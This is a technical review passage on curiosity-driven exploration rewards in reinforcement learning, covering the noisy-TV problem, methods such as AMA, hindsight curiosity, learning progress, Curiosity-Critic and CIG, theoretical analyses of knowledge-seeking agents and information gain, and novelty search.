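The network learns the variance from a training loss that, for each pixel, equals squared error / variance + λ × log(variance). Predicting a larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second. For a given prediction, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the mean squared error divided by λ. The mean squared error includes mistakes that more training would fix, so a variance estimate that fits the current errors too well will cancel the reward for learnable things along with the reward for noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation between the two, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in the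 unfamiliar territory the agent is supposed to explore.

In the grid-world tests, the noisy TV hardly affected AMA, but agents using ordinary prediction error or RND visited far fewer states when it was present. In Mario and Space Invaders, AMA performed best with the TV, but RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better than AMA without it.

The results depend on the settings, though. In the grid world, an AMA agent with λ = 0.1 found 100 new states without the TV and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the TV and 5 with it. Of the settings tested in Mario, λ = 10 gave the longest distance without the TV (1,092) and the shortest with it (451). A designer who tunes the agent without noise could therefore pick the setting that noise hurts most.

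### Making sense of the outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reward based on how well the agent can explain an outcome afterward. The paper uses the example of someone who bets that a die will show a six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but they can explain it once they know the die showed a three, and another bet would not teach them anything about the game.

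After each step, a network called the generator looks at what happened and produces a list of numbers, z, which should contain only the luck involved. A second network, the reconstructor, gets the previous state, the action and z, and tries to reproduce the outcome. The reward is

reward = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + leakage penalty

Without the penalty, the generator could copy the whole outcome into z. Reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, and the agent would have nothing to be curious about. To prevent this, a third network, the critic, estimates how much information z contains about the state and action, and the generator trains to keep this low. For the coin, z only has to record how the coin landed, so reconstruction is perfect, z contains no information about the agent's choice, and the reward is zero.

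Jarrett and colleagues prove that, if λ is small enough, this reward is at least as large as the divergence between the true environment and the agent's model of it. They also prove that the reward falls to zero at the best settings, assuming the networks can represent the environment exactly. So an agent with ideal networks would neither stop too early nor get stuck.

Researchers added the hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, a strong curiosity agent that predicts learned features of future observations, and tested the agent with and without it in a maze with four markers along the way. When blocks in the maze moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the first two markers. When one action filled the view with random pixels, it chose that action endlessly, and RND also did badly. The hindsight agent reached all four markers in every version. When trained on curiosity alone in Montezuma's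 Revenge with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent explored most of the rooms. Each experiment used three runs.

The real networks fall short of the ideal ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reconstruction error became very small but never reached zero, and Jarrett and colleagues found signs that z leaked some predictable information. They note that even a tiny leak can matter in this game, because knowing the room number is enough to predict most of the screen. Whether the penalty catches such leaks depends on how good the critic is.

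### Remembering where the agent has been

Another approach compares each observation with a memory of earlier ones. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) train a network to judge whether an agent could get from one observation to another in a few steps. The agent earns a bonus for observations that are far, in steps, from everything it has stored during the current episode. A later method of this kind, Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance (EDT), uses the distance itself:

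reward = smallest distance between the new observation and any observation in memory

This should help with a TV because its pictures are only one button press apart, however different they look, so an agent that measures distance in steps has no reason to treat a new channel as a new place. But the network first has to learn that the pictures are close together, and every random picture is new to it.

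When Hou and colleagues tested EDT on the handwritten digits, it gave more reward for the random transitions than for the predictable ones throughout the test. They argue that such methods need a large and varied memory before they can tell noise from new places. In their 3D maze, EDT explored more than any other method without noise, but fell behind when noise was present.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

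Learning-progress rewards, which follow an idea Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, measure how much the agent has just learned, whereas disagreement, subtracted variance and hindsight are meant to estimate how much it has left to learn. The agent's reward is the amount by which training reduces its model's error. The model doesn't improve on pure noise, so the agent earns no reward there and doesn't need to estimate how noisy the environment is.

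A reward for reducing prediction error can still reward noise if the error is measured on the same outcome before and after the model trains on it. Suppose the model forecasts 0.5 for a fair coin, the result is 1, and one training step moves the forecast to 0.6. The squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent gets a reward of 0.09. If the next result is 0 and training moves the forecast back to 0.5, the error falls from 0.36 to 0.25, and the agent gets another 0.11. The agent has received 0.20 in total, although the forecast is back where it started and the model has learned nothing about the coin.

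Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method of Hou and colleagues, avoids this by scoring each new outcome before training on it. It uses two networks:

1. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action.
2. When the observation arrives, the agent computes the logarithm of the mean squared error and stores it in a short queue of recent errors.
3. The error model trains on this queue to predict the error from the observation and action. The queue contains errors from before the dynamics model's latest update, so the error model estimates how badly the previous version would have done.
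4. The agent's reward is the difference between the two.

reward = expected previous error − current error

For a fair coin that the model already forecasts at 0.5, both terms equal ln 0.25, so the reward is zero. In a corridor where each visit halves the error, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Because of the logarithm, halving the error earns a reward of 0.69 whether the prediction was bad or already almost perfect. A drop from 0.2 to 0.1 earns as much as a drop from 0.0002 to 0.0001. If the error kept halving, the agent could walk the same corridor forever and keep earning the full reward, although real networks stop improving at some point.

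### What the two theorems prove

Hou and colleagues prove two theorems that connect this reward to the information gain from a dataset about the model's parameters. They assume that each observation equals the model's prediction plus independent, normally distributed noise of constant size. As a further simplification, they assume that the log-probability of the data under any parameter setting is −c × log(mean squared error) plus a constant, with c positive. They also require the trained model to fit the data at least as well as parameter settings drawn from the updated beliefs do on average, which the best-fitting setting always does.

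The first theorem states that

reward ≥ information gain / c

and that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. (One direction of this also requires that different errors always imply different probabilities.) So if the data teach the agent nothing, it gets nothing, which is the property that matters most for noise.

The paper goes further and calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem doesn't show that more information always means more reward. If c = 1, an experience with an information gain of 1 and a reward of 5 satisfies the inequality, and so does one with an information gain of 2 and a reward of 3. The agent would prefer the first, even though it is less informative. The reward in the theorem also differs slightly from the one in the algorithm. The theorem averages the previous error over everything the agent believed possible,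 while the error model averages over recent errors of a single network.

The second theorem is meant to show why LPM needs an error model. Without one, the agent could compare the trained model with a single earlier model, and Hou and colleagues prove that this simpler reward can be negative even when the agent has gained information. Their proof picks an earlier model that fits the data better than the trained one. But they also recommend using the best-fitting model as the trained one, which rules out this counterexample. The error model may still be a good idea because averaging makes the reward less erratic, but the theorem doesn't show that it is necessary.

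### How well learning progress works

On the handwritten digits, LPM's reward was similar for the random and the predictable transitions from the start, and both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA needed about 400 steps, and until then it gave different rewards for the two kinds of transition. An agent can waste a lot of time watching a noisy TV before its noise estimate settles.

The 3D maze had three rooms and 2,176 states that an agent could visit. Hou and colleagues ran each method ten times without any task reward, in a version without noise, a version with a wall of static in the middle room, and a version where standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. LPM visited 1,434 states on average with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the most of any method in both cases. Without noise, EDT led with 1,276 states, and LPM visited about 1,269, calculated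 from its average of 1,347.6 over all three versions.

They also tested a car that has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and returned random observations. The table gives the share of 100 regions (combinations of position and speed) that agents reached, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
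|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME (another distance-based bonus) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least when noise was added, but four methods beat it without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 percentage points from run to run. AMA, which was designed for this problem, did almost as badly as inverse-dynamics curiosity.

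In the Atari games, the noise was again random photographs that appeared when the agent took an idle action, and performance was measured by the game's own score. LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons (three games, each with and without noise). Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise.

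### Old and new rewards on one grid

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, take a slightly different view of progress. They want to reward the agent for the total improvement of its model over everything it has seen. Computing this at every step would be far too slow, but they show that, if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the sum reduces to a simple reward for each step: the current error minus the error that will be left at the end of training. Nobody knows that final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it:

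reward = current error − critic's estimate of the final error

The critic trains on the error that remains after each model update. Early in training, this error is a poor estimate of the final error for learnable things but a good one for noise, where the error hardly changes.

Under this formula, older rewards can be read as guesses about the final error. Rewarding plain prediction error amounts to assuming that the final error is zero. Rewarding the improvement from a single training step amounts to assuming that the error won't change after that step.

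Bhaskara and Wang compared the rewards on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell on the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, and each cell on the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The model had to predict the pattern from the cell's coordinates. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's average error on the learnable cells on the left and the share of the last 5,000 steps the agent had spent in those cells. They averaged the results over five runs.

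| Reward | Error on learnable cells | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND, shown the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND, shown the coordinates | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

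Agents rewarded for prediction error moved into the noisy half and stayed there, and their models predicted the learnable cells about as well as an untrained model. Agents rewarded for one-step improvement did much better, but their models were still worse than those of agents that moved at random. A single training step could produce a large drop in error on any cell, noisy or not, as in the coin example.

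The two versions of RND are the same algorithm with different inputs. The bonus faded as the cells became familiar when the input was the coordinates, but fresh static kept it high when the input was the pixels. RND's resistance to noise therefore depends on whether the designer has already removed the noise from its input.

Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's high error to the time it spent on noisy cells, but it spent less time there than the random agent (41% of late steps, compared with 57%) and still learned far less. A simpler version of their critic, which keeps a separate estimate for each cell, spent only 32% of its late steps in the learnable half and reached an error of 1.91. Something other than the share of time must matter, perhaps the order in which an agent visits the cells.

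Bhaskara and Wang also point out that random movement works unusually well on this grid, because it has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. They tested neither LPM nor ensembles, so their results don't show which of the newer methods is best.

### Noise that the agent triggers

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, return to information gain and to ensembles. Their agent learns a model of the world and plans by imagining sequences of about 15 steps. With ordinary disagreement, such a plan can earn the full reward for looking at the same uncertain spot 15 times, although the first look would settle most of the question. Conditional Information Gain (CIG) deducts what the earlier steps of the plan would already reveal:

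reward = log(disagreement + noise level − part already covered by earlier steps)

Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1, and the noise level is 0.1. The reward for the first step is log(1 + 0.1), or 0.10. If the models' disagreement about the second step is unrelated to their disagreement about the first, the second step's reward is also 0.10. If the models disagree in exactly the same way about both steps, the first step already covers 1/1.1 = 0.91 of the second step's disagreement, leaving 0.09. The second step's reward is then log(0.09 + 0.1), or −1.66.

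Deriving this formula from information gain takes several approximations, the most drastic of which replaces all possible models of the world with five trained networks. If one of the five is right, identifying it yields at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, of information, and a single imagined observation could provide all of it. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by keeping only a summary of how the disagreements at different steps overlap. The resulting reward is no longer a strict upper bound on information gain, but it worked far better. Without this change, an agent in their ant-robot maze stopped making progress early on.

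To test how the methods handle noise, Joseph and colleagues gave agents an action that triggers random observations. In three grid-world tasks, RND, inverse-dynamics curiosity and three other methods dropped to almost no successes. Only CIG and plain ensemble disagreement kept solving the tasks, and CIG solved more. In the ant-robot maze, CIG kept nearly all of its coverage when noise was added, while plain disagreement lost some. In a button puzzle, however, a method that multiplies disagreement by an episodic novelty bonus did better with noise than without it and beat CIG. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this result.

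They describe ensembles as immune to such noise "by construction." That is true when all the models have converged on the same average, but the failures in Mario and Space Invaders show that real ensembles don't always converge. Both groups found that ensembles handle noise well in grid worlds. The groups disagree about richer images, and CIG's noise tests didn't include any Atari games.

### Does ignoring noise raise the score?

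In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taiga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) used the same learning algorithm to compare popular exploration bonuses, including RND, across Atari games. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but on the other hard games they gave no meaningful gain over ε-greedy exploration, where the agent occasionally takes a random action. In games that need little exploration, the methods that did best in Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy.

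More recent results are encouraging but don't fully address that finding. Jarrett and colleagues ran their hindsight agent on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, with sticky actions, and it outscored BYOL-Explore in most of them. But they ran each game only once, and BYOL-Explore is also a curiosity agent. The methods that Hou and colleagues list for their experiments all use an intrinsic reward too. These studies show that a curious agent scores higher if noise doesn't distract it, but not that it beats an agent without curiosity across many games.

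A curiosity reward that ignores noise also can't stop noise from making a task harder. In Montezuma's Revenge, sticky actions reduced the number of rooms the hindsight agent discovered by around 25%, but its score per game by around 75%. Jarrett and colleagues point out that sticky actions make the game harder whatever curiosity reward the agent uses.

Bank Heist shows that more exploration doesn't always mean a higher score. The player drives around a maze, robs banks and escapes the police, and the banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves and returns. A curious agent can get stuck going in and out and dropping dynamite, because it can't predict where the banks will be or when the dynamite will explode. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), an earlier version of the paper by Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, reports that this trap raised the score,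 because banks sometimes reappeared right under the car. Their noise-resistant agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly. Jarrett and colleagues found the opposite with their agents. BYOL-Explore fell into the trap and scored badly, while the hindsight agent scored far higher.

In the 2022 version, Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured how much of the maze the car covered rather than the score. Their AMA agents, which had no task reward, learned that the police don't chase a car that hasn't robbed any banks. Four of the five agents used this to explore the maze well or extremely well in very long games without a single robbery, while the fifth stopped exploring.

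## What a perfectly optimized exploration reward selects

A curious agent can explore badly because it learns badly or because its reward is wrong. If the agent would get a large bonus for entering an unseen room but never learns the jump that leads there, the reward is fine, and a better learning algorithm would solve the problem. But if the agent can earn the most reward by tossing a coin forever, a better algorithm makes exploration worse, because the agent becomes more likely to settle on tossing the coin.

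Experiments with trained agents mix these faults. A mathematical analysis can separate them by assuming that the agent maximizes its reward perfectly and working out what it would learn about its world.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to learn about its world. It starts with a list of possible worlds and a prior, which gives each of them a probability. Each world specifies how likely every observation is after every action, and the agent's forecast averages over the worlds:

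forecast probability = sum over worlds of (probability of the world × probability of the observation in that world)

Two early reward rules for such agents use only this forecast:

Shannon reward = −log₂(forecast probability of what the agent observed)

Square reward = −(forecast probability of what the agent observed)

Both rewards are higher for less likely observations. If every world the agent considers possible is deterministic, it can only be unsure of an observation because it doesn't know which world it is in, so any surprise teaches it something. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy, which is the average Shannon reward, is then the same as seeking information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds that both kinds of agent eventually behave optimally by their own standards in all deterministic computable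 worlds.

This fails when worlds can be random. The AI researcher Laurent Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent he had introduced two years earlier might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever." *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore defines an agent called KL-KSA, which is rewarded for the information it gains about which world it is in.

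Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. Button A shows 0 in one world and 1 in the other, and button B shows a random digit from 1 to 8 in both. The expected rewards are below. For the Square reward, numbers closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Button A, first press | Button A, later presses | Button B, every press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon (bits) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Square | −0.5 | −1 | −0.125 |
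| Information gain (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the Shannon or Square reward, the agent earns the most by pressing B forever, so it never finds out which world it is in. A longer list of random digits makes B even more attractive.

Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it can't escape. An agent rewarded for accurate prediction would have a reason to enter such a trap, because an agent that always sees the same thing predicts perfectly. For KL-KSA, the trap has no value because there is nothing left to learn. Orseau also argues that an agent can't fake knowledge. It might seize control of an ordinary reward signal and set it to the maximum, but a message it writes to itself contains nothing it didn't already know. This argument applies to exact beliefs. An approximate measure of learning can still reward an agent that learns nothing,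 as when a model's estimate of a coin's chance of heads rises after heads and falls back after tails.

KL-KSA also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Viteri and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only actions still available from the agent's current situation. If an early action permanently cut off a source of evidence, the agent could predict the consequences of every remaining action and still lack that evidence.

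### An alarm that may never ring

To compare rewards on this point, Viteri and colleagues designed a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. Each possible delay is a separate world, and so is the case where the alarm never rings. The agent has an inspect button and two play buttons, and its first press permanently sets the machine's mode.

- In inspection mode, the machine immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, together with a random color. After that, its display stays blank.
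- In play mode, the machine starts by showing a random digit and a random color, which are unrelated to the alarm. Afterward, the display shows 0 or 1, depending on which play button the agent presses, again in a random color.

In both modes, every other observation shows whether the alarm is ringing at that moment. A playing agent will therefore hear any alarm that rings, but it won't know in advance whether one will.

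Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the history collected by one can be used to simulate the history the other would have collected. A decoder, which is a program that may use random numbers, receives the first policy's history but isn't told which world is the actual one. In every possible world, it must produce each history with the same probability that the second policy would have collected it. The first policy may run for longer than the second. The first policy strictly dominates if a decoder can reproduce every finite history of the second to any desired accuracy, but no decoder can do the reverse.

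A decoder can reproduce a playing agent's history from an inspecting agent's by copying the alarm readings, choosing button presses by the playing agent's rule, and picking the colors at random.

The reverse fails because the decoder has to supply the answer that the playing agent never got. If that agent has seen 1,000 alarm readings without a ring, its history is equally likely whether the alarm rings at the next reading or never. The decoder therefore has to predict a ring with the same probability in both cases. If it predicts a ring 30% of the time, it is wrong 70% of the time when the alarm will ring and 30% of the time when it won't. The best it can do in the worst case is flip a fair coin, which is wrong half the time either way. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later.

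If an agent inspects with probability s, the worst-case error in reproducing the startup answer is

error = (1 − s) / 2

An agent's error is 0 if it always inspects and ½ if it never inspects. Always inspecting strictly dominates every policy that sometimes plays.

### Rewards that lead the agent to play

The pseudo-count method infers how familiar an observation is from how much a predictor's probability for it rises after one more sighting. If the probability is ρ before and ρ′ after, then

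pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The alarm machine has only four observations, one for each combination of digit and color (alarm readings reuse two of them). With the simple predictor that Viteri and colleagues chose, the pseudo-count for an observation the agent has seen n times is exactly n + 1, and the reward is 1/√(n + 1).

An inspecting agent sees at most two observations other than 0 in its whole life (its startup answer and a ring), and each further 0 earns it less. A playing agent spreads its observations over more types, so each type has a smaller count and its reward shrinks more slowly. Over 10,000 steps, inspecting earns at most about 201, while holding down the play button for digit 1 earns about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips inspection when the agent sums its rewards over at least 64 steps. The bonus fades for every type of observation,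 as its designers intended, but it depends only on how often the agent has seen an observation, not on whether that observation rules out any world.

The Shannon and Square rewards also lead the agent to play. Viteri and colleagues assign a prior probability of ½ to no ring ever, ¼ to a ring at the first alarm reading, ⅛ to a ring at the second, and so on. The table shows the expected rewards for the first three steps.

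| Step | Shannon, inspect | Shannon, play | Square, inspect | Square, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| First display | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| First alarm reading | 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.75 | −0.625 |

At startup, the answer about the alarm is as surprising as the random digit, so neither reward gives the agent more for finding it out. At the display, the playing agent gets more reward because of the random color. It also gets more at the alarm reading, because the inspecting agent can better predict whether the alarm will ring and so is less surprised. Under these rewards, knowing something reduces the agent's future reward. This holds however much the agent discounts later rewards, as long as it discounts them at all, so making the agent more patient doesn't help.

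Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes later. In the version that Viteri and colleagues test, the agent imagines committing to a sequence of actions and looks only at the final observation:

empowerment = highest possible mutual information between the actions and the final observation

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In play mode, the agent can set the digit to 0 or 1, so its empowerment is one bit whenever the final observation comes from the display. Its empowerment is zero at alarm readings or when the display is blank. An agent that inspects with probability s therefore averages (1 − s)/2 bits per step in the long run, which is highest if it never inspects. This result shows only that control is a poor proxy for knowledge. It is less damaging than the others because empowerment measures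 control, and the playing agent does keep more control over its display.

### Unknown facts that look like certainties

Some rewards measure how varied an agent's behavior is without using any beliefs about possible worlds. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, one button takes the agent to a state that reveals an unknown bit, and the other takes it to one of two states at random. The bit is fixed in any given world, so the informative button always has the same result there, and only the random button produces variety.

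One such reward is the entropy of the states the agent visits. Its best policies always press the random button. Another, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards randomness both in the agent's choices and in their results. If the agent presses the informative button with probability p, its total reward in bits is

H(p) + (1 − p)

where H(p) is the entropy of its choice. The sum peaks at p = ⅓, so the best policy misses the unknown bit two-thirds of the time. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for developing distinguishable skills, does little better in a similar example, with the best sets of skills reading the bit at most half the time.

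Compression progress, one of Schmidhuber's proposals, rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its history. Viteri and colleagues prove a weaker result about it. There are again two buttons, one that shows an unknown bit and one that shows a random bit, and whichever bit the agent sees first repeats forever. A compressor that isn't given the wiring of the buttons receives the same kind of history either way, so it can't reward the agent for choosing the unknown bit. With at least one wiring, a policy that presses the random button earns as much reward as any other. But other policies may tie with it, and the result can change if the compressor is given the wiring.

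This conclusion also depends on what counts as a fact about the world. If the chance bit counted as a second unknown fact, each button would reveal one fact and hide the other, and neither choice would dominate. Whoever lists the possible worlds has to decide whether the bit is a fact or mere luck, a distinction that usually seems obvious in the noisy TV problem.

### Three bits in stages or four at once

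Basing a reward on beliefs about the world avoids paying for pure noise, but the reward can still depend on how the evidence arrives. Orseau and colleagues also studied rewards for how far the agent's beliefs move. If q is the probability of a world before an observation and p is its probability afterward, two of these rewards are

Absolute reward = sum over worlds of |p − q|

Hellinger reward = sum over worlds of (√p − √q)²

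Both favor inspection on the alarm machine. To show where they fail, Viteri and colleagues use sixteen equally likely worlds, each labeled by four bits. The agent first makes a permanent choice between FULL, which reveals all four bits at once, and PARTIAL, which reveals the first three one at a time and never the fourth.

With FULL, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1, and the probability of each of the other fifteen worlds falls from 1/16 to 0. The Absolute reward is 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. With PARTIAL, each bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest. The reward is ½ + ½ = 1 per bit, or 3 for three bits.

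The table adds two other belief-based rewards. The Brier reward is the sum of (p − q)², and information gain is measured in bits. No reward is discounted.

| Reward | FULL | PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |

The Absolute and Hellinger rewards add up the size of every change in the agent's beliefs, even if those beliefs end up close to where they started. An agent that learned all four bits one at a time would earn an Absolute reward of 4, more than twice what it would earn by learning them all at once. An agent maximizing either reward therefore has a reason to learn slowly, and here it gives up a bit of knowledge to do so. This also happens with discounting, as long as each reward counts at least 90% as much as the one before.

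Information gain and the Brier reward avoid the problem because their expected totals depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. For information gain, the expected total is the initial uncertainty minus the expected final uncertainty, because the uncertainties at the steps in between cancel out.

### When information gain works

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain always rewards better exploration when the list of possible worlds is finite, every world has a positive prior probability, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Under these conditions, a policy that strictly dominates another earns strictly more. The Brier reward has the same property, and no policy needs to be able to identify the true world with certainty.

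The prior matters because an agent gets no credit for telling apart worlds that it considers impossible. Discounting can make an agent choose to learn less. Suppose the agent must choose between learning one bit now and learning both that bit and a second one ten steps from now. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the two later bits are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, so the agent takes the single bit.

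With infinitely many worlds, information gain can give good and bad policies the same total, as it does with the alarm machine. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about when, if ever, the alarm will ring. An inspecting agent and a playing agent both eventually resolve all of it, so both earn 2 bits in total. After ten silent readings, the playing agent believes there is only about a 0.1% chance that the alarm will still ring, and this chance keeps shrinking toward zero. However, the worst-case error in reproducing the startup answer is 0 for the inspecting agent and ½ for the playing agent.

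The tie appears only when the agent adds up undiscounted rewards over an infinite future. With any deadline or discounting, information gain favors inspection on this machine, because inspecting gives the agent the information sooner.

How bad the tie is depends on whether errors are averaged or must be small in every world. On average, the playing agent is almost never wrong, because very late alarms are very unlikely under its prior. Its error stays at ½ only because Viteri and colleagues demand accuracy in every world, however improbable. They show that if errors are averaged using the prior, policies that tie on a finite total information gain are equally good, provided they can be ranked at all. With a finite list of worlds, the choice of standard makes no difference. If the least likely of four worlds has a probability of 0.1, an average error of 0.001 means the error in each world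 is at most 0.01. An infinite list has no least likely world, so a large error can keep moving to less likely worlds while the average error shrinks.

Some infinite lists are safe, roughly those that contain the limit of any sequence of worlds on them. The alarm list doesn't, because its worlds with later and later alarms approach a missing world where inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does. If the list included that world with positive prior probability, a playing agent could never tell it apart from the ordinary "never" world, and information gain would favor inspection even over an infinite future.

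### A score for every improvement

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any set of worlds. They make an infinite list of experiments that together approximate everything an agent could do in a finite number of steps. For each experiment, they take the worst-case error in reproducing its results from the agent's history, however long the agent needs to collect it. Then

score = 1 − weighted sum of the errors

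where the weights are positive and add up to 1. If one policy strictly dominates another, it has a smaller error on at least one experiment and no larger error on the rest, so its score is higher. On the alarm machine, only policies that always inspect get the maximum score of 1.

The weights still matter when no policy can learn everything. Suppose there are two unknown bits and the agent's first action can reveal only one. Reading the first bit more often means reading the second less often, so no policy dominates another. Which compromise scores highest depends on weights that someone had to choose.

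The score is also impossible to compute in general. Suppose an agent can reveal an unknown bit whenever it likes. For any computer program, there is a policy that runs the program a little longer at each step and reveals the bit once the program has stopped. This policy is easy to follow, but it reveals the bit only if the program stops. An algorithm that could calculate the score of every such policy could therefore tell which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. The same argument applies to undiscounted information gain. Good policies can still be easy to find, and in this example the agent can simply reveal the bit immediately.

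Viteri and colleagues tested the idea by planning three-step policies for 22 small sets of four or eight worlds. They replaced the full score with the average error over all 128 possible three-step plans, and measured each policy's error on the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans. Minimizing the average error did better than maximizing the Brier reward in 18 sets and worse in 2. But a policy that minimized the largest three-step error, while earning at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy, beat the average-error policy in 15 sets and lost in 6.

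In another test, they picked six three-step policies for each set, one for each planning method, and checked whether newly planned policies could reproduce the records of all six with a worst-case error of at most 0.02. The table shows in how many of the 22 sets the new policies did so.

| What the planner optimized | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 1 | 4 | 16 |
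| Average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Brier reward | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Pseudo-count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The new objectives did best with five steps but not with four. In an earlier benchmark with ten sets of worlds and a different measure, a version of the score never beat the Brier reward and lost to it five times. Viteri and colleagues designed the later comparisons after looking at the cases, and they don't claim their approach is better in general.

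### Does a better optimizer explore worse?

On the alarm machine, optimizing an exploration reward can leave an agent with a less useful record than not optimizing at all. An agent that picks its first button at random inspects a third of the time and has an error of ⅓, while a perfect maximizer of the Shannon reward, the Square reward or empowerment never inspects and has an error of ½. The total for each of these rewards depends only on the probability of inspecting and falls as that probability rises. Every gain in reward therefore makes exploration worse, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law.

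Under the maximum occupancy principle, whether improving the reward reduces an agent's knowledge depends on how often it presses the informative button at first. An agent that never presses it would gain both reward and knowledge by pressing it up to a third of the time. An agent that starts out pressing it half the time would lose knowledge as it improved its reward.

Even under a sound reward, a policy that earns more reward can have a worse record in some respects. In one of the 22 sets, the policy with the highest Brier reward over four steps could reproduce the record of the best three-step policy only with an error of 0.072, because the extra step made a different compromise more rewarding. With five steps, the error was practically zero again.

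Trained agents may also avoid some of these failures, because the proofs only cover what a finished policy learns when it acts. An agent in training usually tries all the buttons many times, and may collect evidence that its final policy never would. The alarm machine is also an unusually harsh test, because a single press determines what the agent can ever find out.

In the 22 small sets, which weren't built to defeat any particular reward, perfect planning for the pseudo-count bonus mostly didn't help. With five steps, it reproduced all six records in 5 sets, compared with 4 for random actions. Both succeeded in 3 sets when Viteri and colleagues allowed an error of 0.01, and in 12 when they allowed 0.05.

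## Novelty search when the space of behaviors is vast

Novelty search rewards any candidate that behaves differently from earlier ones, and some differences take no skill to produce. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing two walls from the hard maze, which novelty search had solved in 39 of 40 runs. Robots could now drive out into a large empty area, and novelty search reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs.

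A robot that drove into the nearest wall of the closed maze stopped where others already had, so it had to steer around walls to reach a new place. In the open maze, it could reach one by leaving at a slightly different angle.

Suppose each robot that leaves the maze drives 50 meters in a straight line, and earlier robots have left at angles 10 degrees apart. Their end points are 8.7 meters apart, so a robot that drives midway between two of them stops 4.4 meters from each. With k = 2, its novelty score is 4.4. Another robot, still inside the maze, learns to turn a corner and stops 2 meters past the spot where two earlier robots got stuck. Its score is 2. Selection favors the robot that left, although it has learned nothing about mazes.

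Novelty scores outside the maze fall slowly as the area fills up. If robots can stop anywhere within 50 meters, covering the area with one robot every 2 meters takes about 2,000 robots. A closed maze measuring 10 by 10 meters takes 25.

Fitness-based search did no better in the open maze, reaching the goal in 2 of 100 runs, which isn't significantly different from novelty search's 5. The failure of novelty search therefore isn't a reason to go back to the task score. Lehman and Stanley didn't report results for random selection on this map, so it isn't clear whether selecting for novelty or fitness helped at all.

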